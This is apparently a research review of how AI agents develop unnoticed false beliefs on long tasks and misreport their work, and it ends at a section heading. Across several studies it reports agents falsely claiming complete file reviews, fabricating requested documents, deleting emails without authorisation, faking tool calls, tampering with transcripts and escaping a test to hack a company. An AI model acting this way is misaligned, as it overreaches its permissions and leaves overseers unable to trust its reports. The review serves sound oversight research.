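The researchers had OpenAI's Codex classify the wrong answers and checked a sample by hand. Between 52% (for GPT-5.4) and 69% (for Kimi K2.6) of errors came from the length of the task, because the agent forgot something, used the wrong version of the analysis, or built on an earlier mistake. The largest group was *cascade errors*, in which the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from a wrong earlier result. One early mistake can count many times, once for each later answer it spoils, so the figures measure how far mistakes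 spread. Agents may make new mistakes much less often.

An overseer who checks only the latest step of a cascade will find correct code and sound reasoning. The agent also becomes less likely to catch its own mistake. On average, the agents took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a task than early in it. Xu and colleagues suggest that they were relying on earlier results and checking less.

In another experiment, the researchers cleared the notebook's variables partway through, so the agent had to rebuild its results from the conversation. The agent then did slightly better on tasks where it had been doing badly or moderately well, and much worse on tasks where it had been doing well. Some of this could be chance, because a task that goes unusually badly in one run will tend to go better in the next. But the pattern fits the idea that stored results preserve mistakes as well as correct work.

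### Writes that only seem to have worked

After an agent changes something, it usually learns the outcome from the tool's reply. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, explain why the reply and the outcome can differ even when the agent and the tool both work as designed:

- A payment goes through, but the connection times out before the reply arrives. If the agent assumes that the payment failed and tries again, it may pay twice.
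- A service applies only part of a request and still reports success. An invoice may then exist without its amount.
- An update succeeds, but the database has several copies and the agent reads one that hasn't received the update yet. A fresh read made too early can therefore mislead the agent.

In the first case, the agent does get an error message but draws the wrong conclusion from it. If the second payment succeeds, the reply to it will look like a normal successful retry.

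*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that noticed an error, set out to fix it and never checked the result. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and had to process a $10,350 expense claim in three business programs. Part of the task was to enter a bill dated 20 March 2026 in an accounting program and pay it.

1. **Step 124 of 210.** The agent opened the new bill and saw the date 19 March. It noted the error, planned to correct it and clicked "Edit Bill".
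2. **Step 165.** The agent had made the payment, and the program showed the bill as "Paid" with nothing due. The agent judged this a success and ticked off both the bill and the payment in its to-do list. Its notes no longer mentioned the date.
3. **Step 210.** The agent declared the task complete and reported that the bill was "dated 2026-03-20".

The date in the database was still 19 March. The program raised no error, because a bill with the wrong date can be paid like any other. "Paid" was accurate, but only about the payment, and the agent treated it as evidence that the whole bill was right. The tick next to the bill on its to-do list then gave the agent another reason not to check the date in later steps.

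Shi and colleagues think the agent based its final report on what it had planned to do. It may have believed that it had saved the correction. We can't tell from the steps they describe, but an overseer who searched the transcript for the bill's date would at least have found the warning at step 124.

In another of their cases, the agent did check its work, but the check misled it. It had to create a customer record for a company called Arcturus Digital. Because it also filled in the name of a contact person, Elena Vasquez, the program created a personal record under her name. The agent noted that it had created the company and attached two invoices and a payment to the record. About 50 steps later, it opened a balance report, found "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of 55,000 dollars, and took this as confirmation.

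The balance was right because the invoices and the payment were all attached to the same wrong record. The test's automatic check searched for a customer named Arcturus Digital and found none, so the agent lost 10 of 33 points for this one mistake. A human bookkeeper might have been more lenient, since the company's name appeared on the record.

A simpler example comes from one developer's small test of browser agents. An agent logged in to a website and saw a "Logout" link, which it correctly took as a sign that the login had worked. It then clicked the link and logged itself out. The page now had a "Login" link, and the agent reported that link as proof of a successful login. This is only an illustration, since it happened in 34 of 89 runs with one older model on one website, and another model on the same page stopped before logging itself out. But it shows that an agent can fit a new observation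 to a conclusion it has already reached.

### Changes that someone else makes

A tool's reply describes the world at the time the tool ran, and it stays in the agent's context unchanged. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that ships orders of at least 100 dollars for free. An agent reads the 100-dollar minimum in a settings file, and someone then lowers it to 50. When a user asks whether a 60-dollar order ships free, the agent says no. The answer is wrong, but the agent read the right file and reasoned correctly, and the transcript supports its answer.

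The researchers tested this with 40 questions about documents in a folder. Each agent first read a false version of a key fact, and software then immediately restored the true version. The agents could search the folder and read files again at any time. The table shows how many questions the agents answered correctly.

| Model | No warning | Warning that the file had changed | No change to the file |
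|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 40 |

The warning helped less than one might expect, since an agent only had to reread the file to get the right answer. When the researchers' software updated or removed the old text in the context, all three models got all 40 right. Real files rarely change at the worst moment, so the test doesn't measure how often such errors occur in practice.

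*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model could miss every change in one task and catch every change in another. In the first task, an agent had to book a clinic appointment that fitted a user's calendar and other requirements. After the agent had seen where a session would take place, the software moved the session without announcing it. With no further information, Claude Opus 5 completed none of 16 bookings correctly. With a reminder to check and a link to the session's page, it completed two correctly, and it followed the link in only one run. When the confirmation page showed the new location, it completed 15 correctly.

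In the second task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the policy's limit changed while the agent was working. The right amount was the claim minus the deductible, or the current limit if that was lower. Suppose a customer claims 900 dollars with a deductible of 100, and the limit drops from 1,000 to 500. An agent that still uses the old limit approves 800 dollars instead of 500, and the form accepts either amount.

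Opus 5 looked up the policy again in all ten cases and got them all right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the program showed the current policy again before approval. The insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions did not, which may explain why Opus 5 checked again only in the insurance task, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The samples are small, with one run per case and condition, and Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in their paper.

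### Details that a summary drops

When a harness compacts a long conversation, the model continues from a summary. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary:

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

In the airline example, the gift-card refund might have gone through in one history and be on hold in the other. If both summaries contain only "refund processed", the model can't tell which history it is in. Nothing in the summary shows that the hold was left out. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers and exceptions to general rules are among the first things that summaries lose.

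Summaries can also omit what the user has allowed the agent to do. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, the model used in the MD5 experiment. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions.

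In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The mail program deleted the emails as requested, and the deletions fitted the summary's description of the task. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the missing instruction was not the only cause. The 100 sessions came from only 20 random starting points, each continued with five different messages, so the exact rates are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

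The researchers then inserted similar instructions into other long conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one set of agent transcripts, some summarization methods kept around 90% of the instructions when the conversations were about 10,000 tokens long, but this share fell as the conversations grew.

Compaction harms some kinds of work more than others. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents' search performance got worse at later compactions, while their coding improved. This is probably because a coding agent's work stays in its files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction tends to keep what an agent can read again from disk. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A test that only checks whether the finished program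 works would miss most of that loss.

In the same paper, saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not consistently work better than an ordinary summary, even though nothing was permanently lost. Perhaps agents rarely look for a detail when nothing in the summary suggests that it is missing.

### Where to expect silent divergence

These experiments used different agents and tasks, so we can't tell from them which route is most common in real work. Some conditions probably make unnoticed wrong beliefs more likely, though most of this is inference.

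If other people or programs can change a fact, the risk that an agent's copy is out of date should grow with the time since the agent read it. Suppose each record in a database has a 1% chance of changing in any hour, independently of the others. If an agent reads 50 records and acts on them two hours later, there is a 63% chance that at least one has changed. These numbers are invented, but agents on long tasks in shared systems probably need to reread records even if they make no mistakes of their own.

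There is more direct evidence for the role of dependence on earlier results. In LongDS-Bench, accuracy dropped sharply as requests drew on more earlier turns. Xu and colleagues tested only data analysis, but it seems reasonable to expect the same in bookkeeping or software work, where one wrong entry can cause errors in many others.

The two SaaS-Bench cases suggest that what an agent checks matters too. The word "Paid" and the 55,000-dollar balance would have looked the same whether or not the agent had made its mistake, so neither could have revealed it. Reading the bill's date or searching for the customer by company name could have. Wrong beliefs probably go unnoticed more often where agents mostly look at totals, status labels and success messages, but this is a guess from two cases, and none of these studies measured it.

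## How often are agents' reports false, and could the agents have known better?

The agent that saved a bill with the wrong date also told its user that the date was right. Several research groups have measured how often agents report falsely by comparing their reports with what they did or with the state they left the system in. The rates range from a few percent to more than 90%. The studies tested different agents on different tasks, and they also calculated their percentages over different groups of runs.

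### Three rates from the same runs

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents operate simulated robot arms. Each agent decided when to stop, and software then checked the result without telling the agent. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, declared the task complete in 94.6% of its runs, and 26.0% of those declarations were false. It made these false declarations in about 25% of all its runs and 82.1% of its failed runs.

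Someone who has just read "task complete" needs to know how often such claims are false. The share of failed runs that the agent reports as complete shows how likely it is to admit a failure. A company that wants to know how many false reports it will receive needs the share of all runs that end in one.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a simulated two-armed robot. The next table gives all three rates for both tests, some calculated from the published figures.

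| Agent and test | False success claims per 100 runs | Per 100 failed runs | Per 100 success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5, RUIBench | 25 | 82 | 26 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra, RUIBench | 20 | 71 | 22 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra, CodeActionBench | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5, CodeActionBench | 15 | 27 | 27 |
| Opus 5 in the researchers' own harness, CodeActionBench | 17 | 34 | 27 |

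The rates also respond differently to the difficulty of the task. Let $f$ be the share of runs that fail, $q$ the share of failed runs in which the agent claims success, and $r$ the share of successful runs in which it does so. The share of success claims that are false is then

$$\frac{fq}{fq + (1-f)\,r}$$

Suppose an agent always reports its successes and also claims success in 80% of its failures. If it fails 10% of its tasks, about 8% of its success claims are false. If it fails 60% of them, about 55% of its success claims are false, even though it still admits the same share of its failures. An overseer who trusts an agent's claims on easy work therefore can't assume they are as reliable on hard work.

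We can't calculate any of these rates from users' complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a delegated task, for instance by misrepresenting what it had done. People rarely post about uneventful runs, and they can't complain about a false report they never noticed. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

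### Incomplete file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents overclaim, for example by saying they read a file they never opened. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's infrastructure settings, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, checking 240 files of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from 519 documents. In each task, the agent must then write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped its review.

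The researchers tested eight commercial models in their developers' own coding tools and four open models in Claude Code. Every commercial model's context window was large enough to hold all the files for any one task. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code. There were 1,140 runs in total.

Software counted a file as touched if any tool output in the transcript contained at least one line of text found only in that file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the report claimed a complete review, didn't mention the gap or disclosed it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two kinds of report misleading, and these made up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews.

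| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
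| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| All models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80% |

Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini, which had 40. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually said nothing about the files it had skipped. A reader who takes silence to mean the review was complete would be misled by Grok about as often as by Fable 5. When Opus 5 skipped files, it always either admitted it or claimed the review was complete.

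The researchers did not record how many of the 366 complete reviews the agents reported as complete. Even if the agents reported all of them as complete, 409 of 775 such claims would be false, so the share of false claims in this test was at least about 53%.

The test counts a file as touched if the agent read even one line of it, so it misses some false claims. Agents read everything in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, and the test would not have caught a claim to have read every file in full. The test is also strict in one way, because a single untouched document out of 519 makes a review incomplete. But small gaps don't explain the result, since agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

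The false claims also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task, such as stored payment-card numbers or a disabled response to a fraud alarm. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof task, where the errors are hard to spot. But readers of those reports knew that the review was partial. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the evidence for it and 1.8% when they had not, so most of the misses in incomplete reviews probably came from unread text.

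These rates describe large, tedious reviews. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce false claims, and agents may report much more accurately on short tasks. The researchers developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The judge, itself a Claude model, had to interpret the wording of reports from three other Claude models.

### Dividing the reading among helpers

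If agents skip files because there are too many, they might do better by giving parts of the job to helper agents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring helpers in half the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

| | No helpers | Helpers required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
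| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46% | about 31% |

Users were less likely to receive a misleading report when agents used helpers, because more of the reviews were complete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose this in its report. Incomplete reviews with and without helpers may not be comparable, since helpers may have completed the easier ones. Some of the groups are also tiny, such as Opus 5's six incomplete reviews with helpers.

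A lead agent may also be less likely to notice a gap, because it may see only its helpers' summaries. Smyth and colleagues write that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on helpers' claims without verifying them. The lead agent could then give a false account of the review even though nothing in its context contradicts that account.

### Robots and household tasks

Robot tasks are useful here because a camera usually shows whether the task succeeded, for example whether a cup is on the shelf. Bai and colleagues found that agents often declared success without looking again. They examined false claims on 23 of the 30 tasks and found that Claude Code had made no further observation before 69.7% of them, and Codex before 92.1%. On a real robot arm, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and wrongly declared the task complete.

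The way an agent gives commands also affects how often its reports are false. When Claude Code sent one action at a time, it failed 38 of 90 runs and claimed success in 27 of those failures. When it could write short programs that combined several actions and observations, it failed 22 runs and claimed success in 19 of them. As with the helpers, the agent made fewer false claims overall, but it reported a larger share of its failures as successes, so the remaining failures were harder to recognise from its reports.

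Bai and colleagues then added software that checked each grasp and placement and told the agent if one had failed. The checks made almost no difference: false claims went from 14 in 16 failed runs to 13 in 16. With automatic retries, the figure was 15 in 20. An agent can grasp and place every object successfully and still arrange them wrongly.

In CodeActionBench, an agent ends its run by calling a "done" function with a written report and a true-or-false field for success. Some agents ran out of time or tool calls before doing so, which makes their rates of false claims harder to compare. Opus 5 claimed success in 34% of its failed runs with the researchers' own harness and 27% with Claude Code, but with Claude Code it more often hit a limit before making any claim. When it did make a claim about a failed run, the claim was false 48% of the time with either harness.

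In the two robot tests, GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, claimed success in 71% of its failures on RUIBench but in only 3 of 20 on CodeActionBench. The tasks, tools and instructions differ, and 20 failures is a small sample. Perhaps the true-or-false field helped, because it made a failure as easy to report as a success. Either way, an overseer can't infer from one test how often a model will admit failure in another setting.

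Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested how well agents judge their results when they aren't told whether an action has worked. Their benchmark, VIGIL, puts an agent in a simulated home, where it sees one first-person image per step and must report the outcome at the end. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with each of 20 models, including some from 2025 that are much weaker than current ones.

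Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some models failed to report their successes. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it used up its remaining steps without reporting that it had finished.

In one kind of task, the agent only had to look at an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp was on. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 90% of these episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 46%, so Claude Sonnet 4's false reports can't all come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

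When Chen and colleagues told the agents whether an object was out of reach or their path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports dropped by 23 percentage points. But the share of episodes in which it reached the goal and reported correctly rose by less than one point, and more episodes ended without a report. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points. Four other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already been better at matching their reports to the result, and they gained 12 to 13 points in correctly reported successes.

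False success also occurs on τ²-Bench and on AppWorld, a test with simulated everyday apps. In SWE-chat's records of real coding sessions, agents give unfaithful accounts of their work. A later section covers these cases.

### Did the agents believe their reports?

None of the rates above separates honest errors, which the agent believes, from misreports, which it doesn't believe. Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim so that nobody has to infer the agent's intentions, and a robot test only compares a claim with the outcome.

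The agent may also have no belief about whether its report is true. As the third section explained, models sometimes combine facts only when a question calls for it. An agent could write "I reviewed all 519 documents" because such reports usually contain a sentence like that, without comparing the files it opened with the files it was given. In that case, it would not have miscounted the files or hidden the true count.

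Two of the results fit this possibility well. Smyth and colleagues found about the same rate of false claims at both extremes of how much the agents had read. If agents had lost count of the files, they should have made fewer false claims after reading very little, since the gap is then hard to miss. In VIGIL, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress towards its goal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agent may have misjudged the situation, or may use the success report as its default way of ending an episode, but they can't tell which from its behaviour.

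### Evidence that agents knew

The best evidence of misreporting comes from agents that work around an obstacle without reporting it. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 200 tasks they could not complete as instructed. The researchers disabled tools or asked for documents that did not exist, then had GPT-5 judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

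| What blocked the task | Behaviour measured | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Did not report the problem | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacked the information | Did not report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the problem | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
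| The document did not exist online | Did not report the problem | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last group of tasks, agents also passed off an invented document as the requested one in an average of 45% of cases. Some wrote the document themselves, saved it under the requested name and then analysed it. An agent that believed it had downloaded the document would have no reason to write one, so writing one is good evidence that the agent had noticed the download had failed.

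The logs suggest the same. In one, the agent searched a file for a drug's dose and the log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave a specific dose. This is weaker evidence than a fabricated file, because an agent can receive a line of output and ignore it. The researchers picked ten logs to illustrate the behaviour, so these logs can't show how common it is.

Guo and colleagues call all of this "upward deception", by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their managers. But their formal definition requires only that the report make the work look more successful than it was, so it also covers an agent that wrongly believes it succeeded.

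The researchers also changed the instructions without giving the agents any new information about the files. For three of the models, they removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, and the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. A fixed format may leave no place to mention a problem, so part of the original rate reflects what the user asked for. When the researchers told the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, concealment fell from 64–83% to 25–50%.

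In the conference version of the same work, Guo and colleagues gave agents a tool for reporting failure. With a broken file reader, the share of unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25%. With a missing download tool, it fell only from 97.5% to 87.5%. The first drop shows that the agents could often detect the failure with the information they had. But a tool named for reporting failure may also prompt an agent to look for one, so the drop doesn't prove that the agents had been hiding failures.

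### Evidence in the context may go unused

The strongest result from the robot tests raises the same difficulty. Bai and colleagues took runs that had ended in a false success claim and showed a fresh judge the final camera images, which the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's cases and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model with an empty context. (A judge that called every run a failure would score 100%, so these figures also need to be read with its rate of false alarms.)

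So the images often contained enough evidence for the same model, acting as judge, to see that the task had failed. The agent's false report was therefore avoidable, but not necessarily a lie. The judge only had to answer one question about a few images, while the agent had a long history full of its own plans and commands, and no one had asked it to look for signs of failure. It may have failed to use the evidence, like the agents in the previous section that acted on an old value even though the new one was in their context.

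A claim about which files were read can also take more work to check than it seems. To find one unread document among 519, the agent has to compare a long list of files with everything it has opened, including through searches that returned lines from many files at once. An honest agent could easily get this wrong, but honest error is a much less convincing explanation when the agent has read only a tenth of the files.

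Smyth and colleagues describe a kind of false report that looks more like a misreading. They gave a model a mathematical proof with a defective step and asked it to approve the file. In some reports, the model restated the step correctly and then approved the proof, apparently because it recognised a familiar argument and filled in what should have been there. It also wrote in these reports that every step had a justification, although the defective step was the only one without any. The model may have believed this too, since it was describing the proof it expected. But in some reports it also claimed to have checked the proof line by line, and it is less clear what belief, if any, that claim was based on.

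The evidence supports misreporting most clearly where agents invented a source and presented it as real. For most incomplete reviews and failed robot tasks, it supports only the weaker conclusion that the agent could have discovered the truth from what it already had but wrote its report without doing so.

### What training rewards

An agent can learn to make false reports without planning to deceive anyone, simply because training fails to reward true ones. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from practice tasks that a coding agent had built to train smaller models. The model being trained had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. In two attempts, it tried an unauthorised route and the tool rejected the delivery. It then admitted the error to the user in one attempt, but claimed in the other that the delivery had happened.

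In both attempts, the trainee later obtained permission and delivered the clips correctly, and both received full marks. The automatic grader checked the clips, the receipt and the final state, but not what the trainee had told the user. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all attempts score the same, it favors none, so the truthful message gained no advantage.

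This is a single case, from the ordinary coding agent that Huang and colleagues used as a baseline for their own method. The false claim also did not affect the grade. A grader that relies on the report can reward false claims. Suppose it gives one point for apparent success and none for an admitted failure, and accepts false claims of success 30% of the time. An agent that cannot do the task then earns 0.3 points on average by claiming success and none by telling the truth.

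Smyth and colleagues consider, but do not test, two ways training might lead to overclaims. Graders may reward reports that look successful, so the model learns to produce them. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports, so it never learns the difference between finishing a task and saying it has finished. That difference would first appear on long, tedious tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

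They do cite evidence for the first from OpenAI, which blamed graders of this kind for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Later OpenAI models have mixed results. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 always disclosed that a document did not exist, but it failed to report a missing download tool in 72.5% of cases. The GPT-5.6 models gave misleading accounts of 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Training may have taught these models to admit particular kinds of failure without making their reports accurate in general.

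### What developers and METR report

AI developers now test for some of these behaviours themselves and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work.

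General assessments can give much better results than OverclaimBench. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, in Mythos 5. It expected the same of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. On OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 was misleading about 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. Both findings can be true because Anthropic's assessment covers many kinds of misbehaviour, while Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks and looked only at runs in which the agent had left something undone.

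In its system card for a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic also found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often complied when a developer told it to assert something it knew to be false. That is misreporting in the strict sense, even though the developer asked for it. An agent that skips files and claims a complete review does so without being told to, so a test of one behaviour may reveal little about the other.

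OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Six days later, OpenAI expanded this warning and advised readers to consider the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model can recognise a test. Astra's very different results in the two robot tests illustrate the problem.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, also reported in May 2026 that agents had fabricated accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. In the same report, which covers the risks of leading models and which Smyth and colleagues cite, METR found more cheating on its hardest tasks, as one would expect if agents are more likely to fake results when the real work is difficult.

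METR later investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent is unlikely to fake a tool call by mistake, so this is stronger evidence of misreporting than any false claim of a finished review. It also weakens the usual way of catching such claims, because an overseer can check a report against the transcript only if the agent cannot alter the transcript.

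## Can questions or activation probes reveal a wrong belief?

A false report doesn't by itself show whether the agent believed it. To find out, an overseer needs other evidence of what the agent believed, ideally before the report, while there is still time to correct the work. Overseers can look for this evidence with a *consistency probe*, which tests whether an agent's stated or encoded beliefs agree with one another, with its actions or with the transcript.

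Suppose the airline's agent has just called the refund tool. An overseer could copy the conversation, add a question about the gift card, and discard the copy once the agent has answered. They could also run the agent several times from the same point and compare the runs. If they have access to the model's internals, they could train a classifier on its activations. Each method can reveal that the agent has misread its transcript, but all of them can fail when the transcript is wrong.

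### Asking in a side branch

To study the household agents described in the first section, Wang and colleagues asked questions in side branches, which are copies of the conversation that are later discarded, so the questions couldn't influence what the agents did next. They wrote yes-or-no questions about facts that mattered to the task, such as "Is the key currently in the box?", and compared the scores, called logits, that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. If one word's logit is higher by 1, the model is about 2.7 times as likely to choose that word as the other.

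Some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened. To correct for this, the researchers asked each question $q$ again with an empty history and subtracted the result:

$$\beta(h_t, q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h_t, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h_t, q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset, q)\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history and $\ell$ is a logit. If the right answer was "no", they reversed the sign so that a positive value always meant leaning towards the truth.

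Suppose "yes" leads by 1 with the history and by 2.5 without it. The corrected value $\beta$ is then 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The negative value means the history moved the model towards "no", but the model would still answer "yes". So $\beta$ measures how the history changed the model's leaning, which isn't always the answer an overseer would get by asking.

Wang and colleagues applied this measure to 100 cases from their household simulation, ALFWorld, in which the agent had ignored its latest observation when reasoning. The agents formed a strong false belief before seeing the result of their action and mostly kept it afterwards, which the researchers call *belief inertia*. An overlong context doesn't seem to be the cause, because 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia when the researchers deleted everything except the last two turns. Describing the true state to the agents, which had raised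 their success rate, also corrected their measured beliefs.

To check the method, the researchers compared the probe's answers with the agent's next line of reasoning in 100 sampled cases. The probe had given the same answer in 96% of the cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% of those where it implied "yes". A side question can therefore predict quite well what an agent is about to think. But both answers come from the same model reading the same history, so their agreement doesn't prove that one stored belief produced them.

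The agents were small, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, and the researchers chose cases in which the agent had ignored an observation. This selection made a wrong belief afterwards likely, so the results don't show how common belief inertia is. It probably also favoured cases in which the agent had expected the wrong result, since an agent that expected the right result would rarely seem to ignore it.

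The researchers' remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down what it expected, compare this with the observation, and revise a written description of the world before it acts again. Across three simulations, this raised success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points with prompting alone, and about 10 points when the researchers trained the small agents to do it. In one test, it also worked better than asking the agent to reflect several times, even though the repeated reflection used more tokens. But the new observation is already in the prompt when the agent writes its expectation, so the agent may be reconstructing an expectation to fit the result.

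The simulator supplies the right answers in ALFWorld, but the airline's overseer can check the agent's answers only against the transcript. If the tool's reply shows that the gift card is on hold and the agent tells the overseer that the refund is complete, the agent has misread its record. If it answers "on hold" after telling the passenger that she has her money, it is more likely to have misreported. But as the third section explained, the overseer's question may have prompted a lookup that the agent didn't make when it wrote to her.

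### Choices that nobody wrote down

A side question can also create the belief it is meant to reveal. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*. One model secretly chose one of ten numbers or ten named entities, and another tried to identify it with yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers opened a side branch and asked the first model which item it had chosen. The table shows the share of turns on which its choice changed.

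| Model | Numbers | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

In nearly every game, the choice changed at least once. Random sampling can't explain this, because the researchers set these models to pick the most likely token every time. Versions that reasoned in writing first were not consistently more stable.

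The change was often undetectable from the visible answers. A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's games. If a model has said only that its number is even, it can switch from 40 to 60 without contradicting itself. Since the model never wrote its choice down, it may not have had one, and each branch may have produced a new choice that fitted the answers so far. The choices were stable only when they were written in the context.

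The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its side-branch answers the same during the number game. The share of turns on which those answers changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game. So a model's side-branch answers can become more stable while its answers in the main conversation remain inconsistent.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Unlike a secret number, an agent's facts usually have supporting evidence in the transcript, but its plans may be more like the secret number. If an overseer asks which of 519 documents an agent still intends to read, and no list exists, the agent may make one up and give a different one ten steps later. The overseer would learn more by having the agent write the list in its notes at the start and checking its later actions against it.

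### Running the agent again from the same point

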